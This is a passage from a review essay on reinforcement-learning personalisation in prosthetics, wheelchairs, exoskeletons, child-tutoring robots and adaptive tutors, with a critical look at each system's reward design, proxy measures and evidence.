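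Normal knee movement is therefore a proxy for good walking, and the software can achieve it while the person still limps. Fylstra and colleagues suggest that some people may need a different target. They also offer a reason why energy-based searches have had disappointing results with prostheses. An amputee who is worried about falling may walk in a way that keeps them balanced, and if that takes more energy, the search will wrongly attribute the extra energy use to the prosthesis.

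A prosthetic knee can be tuned to copy the person's other knee instead of a standard target. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this in simulation and with two able-bodied people in *Reinforcement Learning Enabled Automatic Impedance Control of a Robotic Knee Prosthesis*. The target moves whenever the walker adapts to the prosthesis, so each keeps adjusting to the other, as X2T and its typists may have done. The system was still able to track the target. But if someone has learned to swing the sound leg oddly to compensate for the other one, the prosthesis would presumably learn the odd swing too.

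### A wheelchair that responds to the heart

Pushing a wheelchair may be one of the few kinds of exercise available to its user, so saving as much energy as possible could be the wrong goal. Pushing also does damage, and between 42% and 66% of manual wheelchair users report shoulder pain. In *PulseRide*, Zahid, Scott and colleagues (2025) built a chair designed to keep the user's effort moderate. Its state includes heart rate, speed, the previous action and eight numbers that a neural network extracts from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Every two seconds, the chair either switches its motors on or leaves them off, and it can't brake.

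Each user first pushes the chair for 135 seconds at different levels of effort to set personal limits for heart rate and speed. A two-second step earns a reward of up to 1.2 when heart rate and speed are both in the moderate zone, and zero or less if the motors are on when the chair is already going fast. Leaving the permitted range earns −1.2 and ends the training episode. The chair then learns from 20 minutes of pushing, which is just 600 steps.

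The reward rule can favor speeding when motor assistance doesn't reduce the user's strain. If the user's heart rate is a little too high while the chair is moving slowly, the reward for each step is at most −0.4. Four such steps total −1.6 at best, which is worse than the single −1.2 for ending the episode by breaking the speed limit. If the strain is likely to persist, running the motors until the chair breaks the limit could therefore give a higher total reward. If assistance brings the heart rate back down, continuing to help is the better option.

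Ten people without disabilities tested the trained chair for five minutes on each of two floors. The table gives the share of time their heart rates were in the moderate zone.

| Floor | Manual chair | PulseRide |
|---|---|---|
| Slate | 72% | 86% |
| Carpet | 43% | 73% |

The chair had trained only on slate, so the result on carpet is encouraging. Triceps contractions also fell, by 42% on slate and 25% on carpet. But the study compared the chair only with one that had no motor. A motor that gave everyone the same push might have produced much of the benefit, so we can't tell how much the learning added. The researchers also told participants to keep their speed in the moderate zone, which would have steadied their heart rates in either chair.

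PulseRide suited some users poorly, which the averages don't show. Three users spent only 34%, 45% and 53% of the time in the moderate heart zone, apparently because they liked to go fast and the chair could not slow them down. Another user's muscles contracted more often with PulseRide than with the manual chair on slate, while time in the moderate zone hardly changed (95.3% against 94%). Zahid and colleagues think the system was right to prioritize heart rate. For someone with a sore shoulder, this would be over-adaptation, because the reward depends on heart rate and speed but not on pushes.

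Heart rate may also be a worse guide to effort for the people who need the chair. Some spinal injuries weaken the nerves that speed up the heart, so a wheelchair user could be working hard without the rise in heart rate that the system relies on. Zahid and colleagues acknowledge that they still have to test the system with wheelchair users.

### Practising on a simulated person

Leem, Lee and colleagues point out that people who struggle to walk could benefit greatly from an exoskeleton but can rarely walk for the hours needed to tune one. A computer can instead test the settings on a simulated person, who doesn't get tired, and run far more trials than any volunteer could.

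Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) took this idea furthest in *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*. They used RL to train a controller on a computer model of the muscles and skeleton of a person wearing a hip exoskeleton, then put the controller straight onto a real device. They reported that it cut the wearer's energy use by 24.3% in walking, 13.1% in running and 15.4% in climbing stairs, with no tuning on the wearer. If that is right, most of the searching in the studies above is unnecessary.

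Ten researchers, including Collins and De Groote, have since disputed it in *Experiment-free learning of exoskeleton assistance remains an unsolved problem*. They argue that the savings are too large for the mechanical power the device supplied, given what physiologists know about how much muscle energy such help can replace. They add that nobody can check the algorithm because the study's team hasn't released code that runs. They conclude that the study's goals have not yet been verifiably achieved, which is a weaker claim than that the method cannot work.

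Both sides have a stake in the answer. The critics include Collins, Slade, Huang and Si, who built many of the methods that simulation would replace. On the other side, NC State's *AI-Powered Simulation Training Improves Human Performance in Robotic Exoskeletons* discloses that Luo and the senior researcher, Hao Su, are co-inventors on intellectual property related to the controller, and that Su co-founded a company that develops exoskeletons. An independent team could settle much of the argument by testing the controller on new people and measuring their breathing.

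Earlier attempts give some reason for caution. In *Testing Simulated Assistance Strategies on a Hip Knee Ankle Exoskeleton*, one experienced user tried an assistance pattern designed in simulation. The pattern saved energy, but the results differed substantially from the simulation's predictions. A common weakness of simulations is the assumption that people keep walking the same way when a machine starts pushing them. *Exo-plore* (2026), Leem and colleagues' framework, instead simulates how a walker's muscles and nerves adjust to the assistance, and extends this to people with impaired gaits.

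Searching a model for the best assistance pattern can lead to one whose benefit the model overestimates. Mohammadzadeh Gonabadi, Pipinos and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing hip exoskeleton assistance pattern based on machine learning and simulation algorithms*, fitted a model to data from ten walkers and used seven search algorithms to look for the pattern that would minimize the energy used in walking. The best result was a predicted reduction of 53%. In the data behind the model, no one's energy use had fallen by more than about 35% compared with the device switched off. The algorithm may have found a better pattern than any the volunteers tried, or a place where the model is wrong. The researchers state that they haven't tested the pattern on anyone.

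Luo's team has so far published results only for able-bodied people. Tests with older adults and people with neurological conditions such as cerebral palsy were at an early stage when the study came out, according to the University of Michigan's *Simulation training improves performance in robotic exoskeletons*. For these users, a sensible compromise might be to let the simulation choose a starting pattern and then check it on the wearer for a few minutes, as Liu and colleagues did with a policy trained on someone else's knee.

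## Robots that respond to children's arousal and engagement

A robot that teaches young children has to learn from the children themselves, because nobody has a model of a five-year-old listening to a story that is as detailed as the simulated walkers engineers can use to tune exoskeletons. The robot has only a few short sessions to learn in, and children rarely explain that a story was too hard. Several teams have therefore used signs of *arousal*, meaning how stirred up a child is, pleasantly or not, and of *engagement*, a looser term that covers attention, interest and taking part.

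### The Tega storytelling robot

Park, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, studied 67 children aged 4 to 6 who were bilingual or learning English in schools around Boston. Some met Tega, an expressive robot with a childlike voice, once a week for six to eight sessions. Tega told a story from a library of 81 picture books while a tablet showed the pictures without the text. The robot asked questions during the story, then invited the child to retell it.

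For each child in the personalised group, the software kept a table of how valuable each action was in each state, and updated it by Q-learning after every retelling. There were 20 states, which combined two kinds of information:

- **Answering, five possibilities.** The child did not answer the robot's question, or answered with or without a prompt, and briefly or at more length.
- **Facial arousal, four possibilities.** A camera and software called Affdex scored how much the child's face was moving, from 0 to 100, and the system recorded which quarter of that child's own range the score fell in.

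Each action was one sentence of a story. The sentences were of six kinds, depending on whether they contained a word new to the child and whether their grammar was below, at or above the child's level. The software treated a word as known if it was among the 1,000 most common in English or the child had used it in a retelling.

The robot had to choose whole books rather than individual sentences, so it counted the kinds of sentence in each book and picked the book with the most suitable mix. When exploring, it favoured books with many sentences of the kinds the child had heard least. The exploration rate was 70% in the first session, then 60%, 50% and 30%, and 20% from the fifth session on.

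### What the reward favours

The reward was half engagement and half learning:

reward = 0.5 × engagement + 0.5 × learning

Engagement is 25n when the child answers and 25(n − 5) when the child does not, where n is the child's arousal quartile, from 1 (calmest) to 4 (most excited). The learning score comes from the retelling. A phrase with a new word and grammar at or above the child's level scores 100, a phrase with only one of these scores 50, and a phrase with neither scores 0. If nothing in the retelling matches the robot's sentence, the score is −100.

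| What the child does | Engagement | Learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, answers, retells a new, hard phrase | 25 | 100 | 62.5 |
| Excited, answers, retells only familiar material | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Calm, does not answer, retells a new, hard phrase | −100 | 100 | 0 |
| Excited, answers, retells nothing that matches | 100 | −100 | 0 |

Park and colleagues included engagement so that the robot wouldn't always choose the hardest book. But answering adds 62.5 points at any level of arousal, while retelling a new, hard phrase instead of a familiar one adds only 50. A calm child who learned the phrase but kept quiet during the story therefore scores the same as an excited child who answered and retold nothing. Some of these children may have understood a question but lacked the English to answer it.

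Tega keeps a separate table for each child, so a quiet child is not at a disadvantage if silence lowers the reward for every sentence equally. The same sentence still ranks highest. But the robot can choose badly if the child's silence depends on a sentence's difficulty. Imagine a girl who goes still and quiet during hard sentences because she is concentrating, then uses their words in her retelling. Each hard sentence earns 0. During easy sentences she chats, with arousal in her second quartile, and later retells only familiar material, so each easy sentence earns 0.5 × 50 + 0 = 25. The robot would learn to give her easy books, although she learns only from the hard ones.

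Park and colleagues scaled arousal to each child because earlier work had shown that young children's ranges differ widely. With fixed boundaries at 25, 50 and 75, a child whose scores never went above 20 would always be classed as calm. If the boundaries were instead based on that child's own range, perhaps at 3, 8 and 14, a score of 15 would count as excited. But the software set these boundaries in the first session, when the robot was new. A child who was thrilled to meet it might therefore be classed as calm for the rest of the term, and one who started out shy might be classed as excited.

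Tega uses arousal both as part of the state and as part of the reward, and mistakes about arousal have different effects in each role. Including arousal in the state lets the robot learn, for example, that a child copes with hard sentences when lively but not when subdued. If arousal turned out not to matter, including it would mainly waste data. Each child supplied data from about 423 sentences, or 3.5 for each of the 120 combinations of state and action. Without arousal there would be 30 combinations, with about 14 examples each.

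The reward is 37.5 points higher when a child's arousal is in the highest quartile than when it is in the lowest, whereas one new word in an otherwise simple phrase adds 25 points. A book that makes a child giggle can therefore earn a higher reward than one that teaches a word. A designer could keep arousal in the state and leave it out of the reward, but Park and colleagues did not test that version.

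### What the children learned

The vocabulary test covered 25 uncommon words, such as "donned" and "clamor", which appeared in only four of the library's books. Both robot groups heard these four books in the even-numbered sessions. For each word, the children chose among four pictures, so guessing would produce an average error rate of 75%.

| Group | Children at the start | Errors before | Errors after |
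|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised robot | 22 | 74% | 51% |
| Robot with a fixed curriculum | 22 | 75% | 61% |
| No robot | 23 | 79% | 75% |

The no-robot group mainly shows that children don't pick up words like "clamor" on their own. Comparing the two robot groups isolates the effect of personalisation, because the robots differed only in how they chose books. The personalised group got about two and a half more words right out of 25. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but its true size is uncertain because each group had only about 20 children.

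The comparison also depends on the difficulty of the books each group heard. Literacy experts had written each of the four books at three levels of difficulty. The fixed robot told them at levels 1, 2, 2 and 3, while the policy guided the choice of level for each child in the personalised group. If the personalised robot told easier or harder versions on average, that difference could explain the gain. A stricter control would give each child the sequence of books that the robot had chosen for a different child.

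The policies themselves, which had not converged after eight sessions, are weaker evidence of personalisation. On average, two children's policies shared the same best action in only 21% of states, which Park and colleagues take as a strong sign that each policy had adapted to its child. But two policies that picked one of six actions at random would agree in about 17% of states, so noise alone could explain a difference this large.

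According to the abstract, the personalised group also used more of the target sentence structures, but the results section gives no syntax scores. On the engagement measures, the personalised group had higher skin conductance and leaned towards the robot more often. These children also leaned back more often, so they may just have been moving more. Their skin conductance was already higher during the opening greeting, when the robot behaved the same way in both groups. They may have been looking forward to the story, or the groups may have differed from the start.

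### Whether faces and sweat measure engagement

Commercial face-reading software can make the problem harder to see. Affectiva, for example, supplies a score named "engagement", which *Differentiating Use of Facial Expression* describes as a measure of facial muscle activation that shows how expressive someone is. A child who is absorbed in a story but keeps a still face could therefore get a low score.

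In Tega's data, children's faces were more active just before they answered a question than before they failed to answer, which supports treating facial activity as a sign of engagement. But the effect was small (r = 0.095) and came mostly from the personalised group.

Adults show a similar pattern. Hu and Gao (2025), in *Facial expression recognition reveals students’ engagement in online class*, compared happy expressions with questionnaires from 54 people learning Chinese online. The expressions correlated modestly with positive emotional engagement (0.31), but not significantly with effort and participation, cognitive engagement or absorption in the lesson. Some learners showed no detectable happiness for an entire class but later said they had enjoyed it.

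Hu and Gao also had observers code what the learners were doing. Happy expressions were more common when people were actively taking part (a correlation of 0.31) and less common when they were listening (−0.31), although both counted as on task. Tega analyzes children's faces while they listen, so if children resemble these adults, a robot that rewards expressive faces will undervalue quiet attention.

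Some evidence supports using children's facial expressions as a signal. *Achievement emotions in kindergarten* found that children who expressed more joy in the first four minutes of an arithmetic session solved more problems correctly over the whole session. Joy is therefore a useful predictor, but perhaps only because children who find sums easy enjoy them more. In that case, a robot that made a struggling child laugh would increase the joy it measured without improving the child's arithmetic.

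Skin conductance has a different weakness in that it responds to too many things. *Explicit metrics for implicit emotions* lists studies of learners that linked it to stress, anxiety and shame, and *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* adds exertion, movement and room temperature. Nandipati, Pal and Mitra (2024), in *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) Morphologies and Prediction of Engagement*, report that studies using it have often had mixed results. They distinguished five patterns in the signal, based on their interviews with seven people who watched videos.

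The answer can also depend on which part of the signal researchers use. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal dynamics of students’ physiological arousal in personalized learning contexts*, recorded two classes of fourth-graders in Shanghai during a lesson on circles. One class used personalised materials that confronted children with their own misconceptions, and the other had an ordinary lesson. During the personalised activities, average skin conductance was almost identical in the two classes, but brief spikes were about twice as frequent in the personalised class, at 5.4 a minute against 2.8.

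The personalised class also scored higher on the test afterwards, 80 against 69. Xue and colleagues did not test whether the children with more spikes learned more, so the scores do not show that engagement produced the learning. They also warn that handling a device can cause spikes, and they advise against treating skin conductance as a direct sign of engagement or of whether an emotion is pleasant. The higher skin conductance in Tega's personalised group is therefore poor evidence that the children were paying more attention. The vocabulary scores are much better evidence that the robot helped.

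### A maths robot for autistic children at home

A robot can also adapt without reading faces. Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot*, put a robot called Kiwi in the homes of 17 autistic children aged 3 to 7, for 41 days on average. Kiwi introduced itself as a space explorer who needed help getting home, and the child helped by playing maths games on a tablet, such as dragging the right number of moon rocks into a box. The tablet had ten kinds of game, each with five levels of difficulty.

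Kiwi used Q-learning to find the best level for each game. A child who made more than five mistakes failed the game. The reward was the game's level if the child passed and minus the level if the child failed. If a child never fails at level 2, fails 10% of the time at level 3 and fails 30% of the time at level 4, the average rewards are 2, 2.4 and 1.6, and Kiwi settles on level 3.

A second reinforcement learner chose how much help to give after a child made a mistake. The least helpful hint repeated the goal ("we need to have a total of five energy crystals"), and the most helpful told the child exactly how many more to drag. The reward favoured giving the least help that kept the child to five mistakes or fewer, and it did not penalise requests for help too heavily.

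Kiwi's choice of difficulty started to settle after more than 100 games, or about ten sessions at the usual pace. Its choice of hint settled after 25 to 50 mistakes or requests for help. One of the oldest children found even the hardest level too easy, and more learning could not fix this because Kiwi had no harder level.

Clabaugh and colleagues measured maths with two parts of a standard achievement test, given before the robot's stay and at the end of it. All 16 children who took the test both times improved, by an average of about 7 points on each part. The abstract also mentions long-term retention, but the second test took place at the end of the stay, not months later.

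People judged the children's engagement from the videos, but technical problems left usable recordings of only seven children. These children were engaged about 65% of the time, with no clear rise or fall over the month. Children who needed easier games were engaged less. Clabaugh and colleagues suspect that these children had to sit through many games that were too hard before Kiwi adjusted. Children who find maths difficult may also be less interested in maths games at any level.

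Clabaugh and colleagues acknowledge that the study had no control group. All the children were in full-time education and therapy during the month, and some improvement could have come from that or from taking the same kind of test twice. Children who start with very low scores also tend to score closer to average the second time, and in this study those who started lowest generally gained most. Even if Kiwi caused the gains, a robot that offered the same games in a fixed order might have done as well. The researchers note that children improved whether or not the system had found the right level for them.

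According to the Kiwi study, autistic children differ too much from one another for the usual randomised trial. That is a reason to compare each child with themselves, but a test before and after can't separate the effect of the robot's adaptation from everything else that happened that month. The robot could have adapted to the child in some weeks and stayed fixed in others, alternating between the two in each home. Because learning carries over from one week to the next, this would not cleanly separate the effects on maths, but it would show whether adaptation kept a child more engaged.

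### Newer trials

Later experiments have not settled whether adaptation helps. In *How adaptive social robots influence cognitive, emotional, and self-regulated learning*, Ackermann, Lange and colleagues (2025) had 120 adults learn Swahili words by placing objects around a room, following a robot's instructions. One robot gave no hints, one gave a hint after every mistake, and two adjusted the number of hints to the person's performance and reported enjoyment. One of these two also tailored its hints to the particular mistake.

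People remembered 2.4 words out of ten with no hints, 2.5 with constant hints, 2.3 with adaptive hints and 3.0 with hints that were both adaptive and tailored. None of the other three conditions differed significantly from adaptive hints alone, and people enjoyed constant hints more than adaptive ones. The participants were adults, and the robots followed a fixed rule rather than learning one. The robots could change the number of hints at most five times in a half-hour session, so the study tested only brief adaptation.

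Ackermann and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with discouraging results. In one, an adaptive robot tutor raised exam performance compared with no tutoring, but did no better than a non-adaptive version. In the other, one robot kept varying its support, while another gradually settled on a single kind for each person. People did better with the robot that kept varying its support, and preferred it. The robot that settled may have over-adapted by giving people more and more of what had worked at first.

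*Meta-Analyzing the Impacts of Social Robots on Children's Social and Emotional Development* reports more favorable results. It found the largest average effect for robots in adaptive roles (1.05 standard deviations, against 0.44 for robots acting as tutors). But the first figure comes from only three studies, and the two figures come from different experiments, which may have differed in much besides adaptation.

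Better evidence would require more data from each child. *Toward Personalized Social Robots for Child Well-being* (2026) reports that studies typically collect one satisfaction rating after a session and see most children only once. Such data can't show how a child responded to each of the robot's actions. Collecting more detailed data by trial and error is risky. Baraka, Couto and colleagues (2022) warn in *Sequencing Matters* that a single wrong step by a robot can make an autistic child unwilling to interact with it again. In their study of 11 children, a hidden observer judged where each child was looking, because the researchers considered eye and head trackers too invasive and too inaccurate for children who move a lot.

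Training a robot on simulated users first can reduce risky exploration. In *Learning-based personalisation of robot behaviour for robot-assisted therapy*, Stolarz, Mitrevski and colleagues (2024) built simple user models from recorded sessions and used them to train a policy that uses both game performance and engagement estimated from a camera. They also tried letting a supervisor correct the robot's choices before it acted. The supervised version seemed to work best, but the test had only six participants, all adults.

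Designers can also let parents choose the goal. *ELLA* (Antony, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a storytelling robot that uses a large language model to write stories around a child's interests and includes words the parents have picked. Ten children used it at home for eight days. Unlike Tega, the robot doesn't depend on a fixed library of books, but it still needs a way to tell whether a quiet child is following.

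Even if a robot could measure engagement perfectly, maximising it might be the wrong goal. In *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 who already had a commercial robot, Qrobot, at home. They randomly assigned half the families to keep the robot and half to put it away for eight weeks. The children who kept it became less anxious, but those who gave it up improved more in social motivation, emotion recognition and empathy towards other people.

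The trial tested access to a robot, not the robot's adaptation to the child. The guardians who rated anxiety, motivation and empathy also knew which group their child was in. The emotion test result depends less on the guardians' expectations because the children took the test themselves. Of the 18 families who gave up the robot and completed the study, 11 reported more shared activities, such as reading or playing outdoors, which may account for much of the improvement.

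## Tutoring systems that choose the next exercise

Tutoring programs can measure learning more directly than a storytelling robot can, because exercises have right answers and the program does not have to infer from a child's face whether a sentence was too hard. But a student may guess the right answer, or know a word today and forget it by next week. An adaptive tutor therefore needs a model of what the student knows, and the accuracy of that model limits how well the tutor can choose exercises.

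### Teaching as a decision problem

Teaching was one of the first uses of sequential decision theory. In 1960 Ronald Howard published an early textbook on Markov decision processes and a two-page article suggesting that computers could fit the order of instruction to each student. His doctoral student Richard Smallwood tried this on real students with a computerised teaching machine, described in a 1962 dissertation, whose policy changed as more students used it. Smallwood's student Edward Sondik then studied how to plan when the true state is hidden, and wrote that the work on teaching had prompted his research. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), now used far outside education, grew partly out of the problem of teaching students whose knowledge can't be observed directly.

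In 1972 the Stanford psychologist Richard Atkinson listed what a theory of instruction would need, and his list matches the parts of a Markov decision process.

| Atkinson's requirement | Part of the decision process | In a vocabulary tutor |
|---|---|---|
| A model of learning | States and transition probabilities | Which words the student knows, and how studying a word changes that |
| The permitted teaching actions | Actions | Which word to show next |
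| Objectives, with costs and payoffs | Reward | A point for each word remembered on a later test, perhaps minus a cost for time |

Atkinson tested this approach on people learning German vocabulary. In the model, each word is unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned for a given student. The student always gets unlearned words wrong and learned words right, but may forget a temporarily learned word while studying others. The reward is one point for each permanently learned word at the end, because in the model students forget all the other words before a delayed test.

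One right answer doesn't show whether the student has learned a word temporarily or permanently, so the tutor has to work with probabilities. Planning a whole session was too complicated, since the tutor would have to consider everything the student might forget along the way. Atkinson instead used a *myopic* policy, which treats each choice as if it were the last and shows the word the student is most likely to learn permanently from that showing.

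Suppose that showing a student a word once makes it permanently learned 10% of the time if it was unlearned, and 40% of the time if it was temporarily learned.

| Word | Unlearned | Temporary | Permanent | Chance of becoming permanent now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never shown | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Right once, some time ago | 20% | 50% | 30% | 22% |
| Right many times | 0% | 10% | 90% | 4% |

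The tutor shows the second word, which the student has half learned. In Atkinson's experiment, students with this policy did 108% better than students who saw words in random order. Students who chose their own words did 53% better than the random-order group, so they had some sense of what they needed to study, but their choices were less effective than the policy's.

Other theories of memory lead to different tutors. If all words are equally hard and each showing cuts the chance of an error by a fixed proportion, the best policy is to cycle through the whole list, whatever the student answers. If students instead learn each word all at once and never forget it, the best policy is to show the word with the shortest current run of right answers. Neither model includes forgetting, so a tutor can be optimal under its own model while students forget much of what it taught.

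### Bayesian knowledge tracing

*Bayesian knowledge tracing* (BKT), which dates from 1995, is a common way to estimate whether a student has a skill, such as adding fractions. It treats the skill as either known or not known and uses four probabilities: that the student knows the skill at the start, that the student learns it from one exercise, that someone who knows it answers wrong (a *slip*), and that someone who doesn't know it answers right (a *guess*). The slip and guess probabilities account for noise in the feedback.

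If P is the current probability that the student knows the skill, s is the slip rate and g is the guess rate, a right answer changes the estimate to

P(known | right) = P(1 − s) / [P(1 − s) + (1 − P)g]

Suppose P, the estimated chance that the student knows the skill, is 0.4, the slip rate is 0.1, the guess rate is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.15. The chance that the student knows the skill and answers correctly is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The chance that they don't know it and guess correctly is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. After a right answer, the estimate is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. The student may also have learned the skill from the exercise, which adds 15% of the remaining 0.25, so the estimate for the next exercise is about 0.79. A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate from 0.4 to about 0.08, and the chance of learning would then have raised it to about 0.22.

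Many tutors combine BKT with a rule called *mastery learning*, under which the tutor keeps setting exercises on a skill until the estimate passes 95%, then moves on. In this example a second right answer brings the estimate to just over 95%, so two in a row are enough. That is reasonable if the guess rate is 20%, because someone who doesn't know the skill would guess right twice only 4% of the time. If each question has two options, the true guess rate is nearer 50%, and a quarter of the students who don't know the skill would pass.

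In effect, the mastery rule rewards the tutor when its estimated probability that the student has the skill passes 95%, which is a proxy for the student having it. Standard BKT also assumes that a skill, once learned, stays learned, so it gives no basis for scheduling later review. Some students never reach the threshold because none of the available exercises helps them. Researchers call this *wheel-spinning* and have built detectors that could alert a teacher.

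### Forty-one experiments

A 2019 review looked for controlled experiments that compared a learned teaching policy with another way of ordering instruction. The reviewers started from papers they knew and followed citations in both directions, up to December 2018. They included a study only if it used student data to learn either a model of the student or the policy itself, so a model with hand-set parameters didn't count. They excluded at least 23 papers that had tested policies only on simulated students, and 19 that had learned policies from existing data but never tried them on students. This left 41 experiments from 34 papers.

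In 21 of the experiments, a learned policy did significantly better than every alternative on at least one measure. Success depended heavily on what the system was choosing.

| What the system chose | Experiments where it beat every alternative | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Which pair to study, such as a foreign word and its translation | 11 of 14 | Two found no difference, and in one the alternative won |
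| Which example of a concept to show | 4 | Two had mixed results |
| Which topic to teach, where topics build on each other | None | All had mixed results or found no difference |
| Which type of activity to give, such as a worked example or a problem to solve | 4 of 10 | Four more found a benefit only for weaker students |
| Actions that served a goal other than learning, such as finishing more levels of a game | 2 of 2 | |

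The reviewers' main explanation is that the successful systems could draw on psychology. Researchers have known since the nineteenth century that people remember more when they space out their reviews, and most of the systems that taught words used a memory model that predicted when a review was due. The two word-learning experiments that found no difference both used a model without forgetting. The one policy that did worse than its comparison was based on Atkinson's model, fitted to data. The schedule that beat it came from a more sophisticated memory model whose parameters had not been fitted to data.

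Psychology also offers some guidance on which type of activity to choose. Beginners tend to learn more from worked examples, and more advanced students from solving problems themselves, a pattern called the *expertise reversal effect*. Mathematics has no comparable general rule for ordering topics, so those systems had to find one in the data, which is difficult when a student's readiness for a topic may depend on everything they have done before.

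The groups of experiments also differed in other ways, so theory may not explain all of the difference in their results. Most of the word tutors taught people who were new to the language and saw the words only in the experiment. The tutors that ordered topics mostly taught school mathematics, which children were also learning in class. A learned policy beat the alternatives in only three of the 15 classroom experiments, although it helped weaker students in four more.

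The alternatives were often weak as well. Of the experiments that found a benefit, for everyone or for weaker students, 71% compared the learned policy only with random ordering or with other learned policies not known to work well. Only such comparisons were used in 35% of the remaining experiments. Random ordering is a fair comparison in some cases, since it spaces out vocabulary quite well, but few of these experiments show that a learned policy improves on a good teacher or an ordinary flashcard program.

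### Policies that work only on paper

Trying a bad policy on students wastes their time, so researchers usually test policies on a simulated student first. The simulator will share the policy's mistakes if researchers make the obvious choice and use the model that produced the policy.

For example, suppose a tutor has time to show 20 words once each or 10 words twice each. The table gives the number of words a student would remember under two invented models. In the first, the student learns a word from one showing and never forgets it. In the second, the student remembers 30% of the words shown once and 80% of those shown twice.

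| Policy | Without forgetting | With forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words, once each | 20 | 6 |
| 10 words, twice each | 10 | 8 |

A designer who used only the first model would choose the first policy and expect it to do twice as well. Testing both policies under both models would show that the choice depends on whether students forget. A table of each policy's results under each model is called a *robust evaluation matrix*. A policy that does well under every plausible model is a safer choice than one that excels only under the model used to produce it.

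The reviewers had used the method themselves, on a tutor that taught fractions to fourth- and fifth-graders. In their first experiment, a single student model overestimated how well an adaptive policy would do, and none of the five policies significantly outperformed the others. Children on one simple schedule completed about 48 problems because the problems were quick, while the other children completed 28 or fewer. The team therefore designed a new policy that gave the quickest problems first and skipped skills the student had already mastered according to BKT. They tested it under several student models, most of which predicted a gain of at least one point on a 16-point test.

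Among 220 children, the average score was 7.97 under the new policy and 8.12 under the simple schedule. Children under the new policy gained slightly more on average between the first and second tests, but the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the explanation is that all the models took the time needed for each problem from earlier records. Students in those records had usually reached the "quick" problems after plenty of practice, and the same problems took much longer when they came first. Using several models did not protect against this error because they all shared the same assumption.

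Another method, *importance sampling*, doesn't use a student model. It reuses the results of past students, giving more weight to those whose exercises the new policy would have been likely to choose. Suppose the old tutor chose between an easy and a hard exercise by tossing a coin, and the new policy always picks the hard one. Only past students who got the hard exercise every time are relevant. After three choices that is one student in eight, but after 20 it is about one in a million. The method is unbiased in principle, but it needs enormous amounts of data for all but short sequences.

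This approach can work with enough students. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues used an unbiased method of this kind to choose policies for a game, then tested the best ones on 2,000 students. The learned adaptive policy beat both random ordering and an expert's design, and raised the reward by 32%. That reward measured how many levels students completed, so the result doesn't show whether they learned more.

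Other estimates from old data can be badly wrong. In a Stanford course project, Bora found that an algorithm changed only about 11% of a tutoring policy's choices but raised the policy's estimated value by 60%. The estimate rose further when Bora made the policy less random. It did not rise this way for a policy that was just as predictable but stayed close to the recorded choices, so Bora attributed the gain to faulty evaluation.

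### A reward that leaves out forgetting

A tutor can also fail because its reward is wrong. *PedagoReLearn* (Hallmark, 2026) simulated a tutor that could teach, quiz or review at each step. The simulated student's mastery of each concept ranged from level 0 to level 3 and never fell. The tutor lost 1 point at every step, gained 1 for a correct quiz answer, lost 0.2 for an incorrect one, and gained 500 when the student fully mastered all the concepts.

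A tutor that repeated teach, quiz and review in a fixed order needed 37.3 steps on average to reach full mastery, and so did one that chose at random. After 2,000 practice episodes, an RL tutor needed 25.3 steps if it tracked only overall progress, and 26.1 if it tracked each concept. The learned policies chose quizzes most often:

| Tutor | Quiz | Teach | Review | Steps to mastery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
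| Fixed order | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 37.3 |
| RL, overall progress | 36.1% | 33.2% | 30.7% | 25.3 |
| RL, each concept | 38.6% | 31.9% | 29.5% | 26.1 |

Hallmark attributes this to the reward. A correct quiz answer cancels the penalty for the step, while teaching and reviewing bring no immediate reward. A student who never forgets also gets no particular benefit from a review.

The bias towards quizzes is small, and quizzes are a reasonable way to learn because recalling something helps people remember it. The drop in reviews is more worrying, because a real student might need those reviews to retain the knowledge. The fixed tutor gave about 12 reviews per student, while the RL tutors gave about 8 because they had fewer steps in total.

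Most of that drop probably comes from the 500-point bonus, not the point for each quiz. Hallmark's tutor used a discount factor of 0.9, so a bonus earned on the 25th step is worth about 40 points at the start. One extra step lowers that by about 4 points, which is more than a correct quiz answer can add. The reward therefore favored finishing quickly much more strongly than it favored quizzing. Removing the quiz point would do little to bring back the reviews.

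A better fix would let the simulated student forget, include the time since the last review in the state, and base the bonus on a test some days later. Atkinson's 1972 tutor used a reward of this kind. The simulation involved no real students, so it shows how a reward shapes a policy but can't show how much learning real students would lose.

Some designers evaluate a system on several goals at once. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* describes a system that assigned activities to online learners without needing a list of skills or data from earlier courses. It compared well with two other methods on learning gains, number of assignments and dropout taken together. Dropout should be included because a tutor that drives away struggling students can end up with a higher average test score. But a good overall result can hide a worse result on one of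 the three measures.

### A mathematics guide for children

Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, built a combined reward into the tutor itself. Children in grades 3 to 5 worked out whether a boat could carry a box of chocolates, while a cartoon monster answered their messages. The software chose one of four replies: a direct hint, a guiding question, encouragement or a smiley face. The reward came at the end:

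reward = questions newly right − 0.013 × hints + 0.1 × "helpful" clicks − 8 if the child quit

The first term of the reward counts how many of eight questions, asked before and after the task, change from wrong to right. Ten clicks on the "helpful" button add as much as one such question, and quitting subtracts as much as the whole test can add. Because the first term ignores questions that change from right to wrong, a child who guesses differently the second time, gaining two questions and losing two, adds 2 to the reward without having learned anything.

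In the first study, the 258 children with the guide improved by 0.84 points on average and the 68 without it by 0.44, but the difference was not significant. The policy was still changing when the study ended. The researchers updated it after every ten children, and groups that small can differ so much in ability that a good policy looks bad or a bad one looks good. For a second study, with 35 children, they trained a fixed policy to imitate the average of the earlier versions. The overall difference was again not significant.

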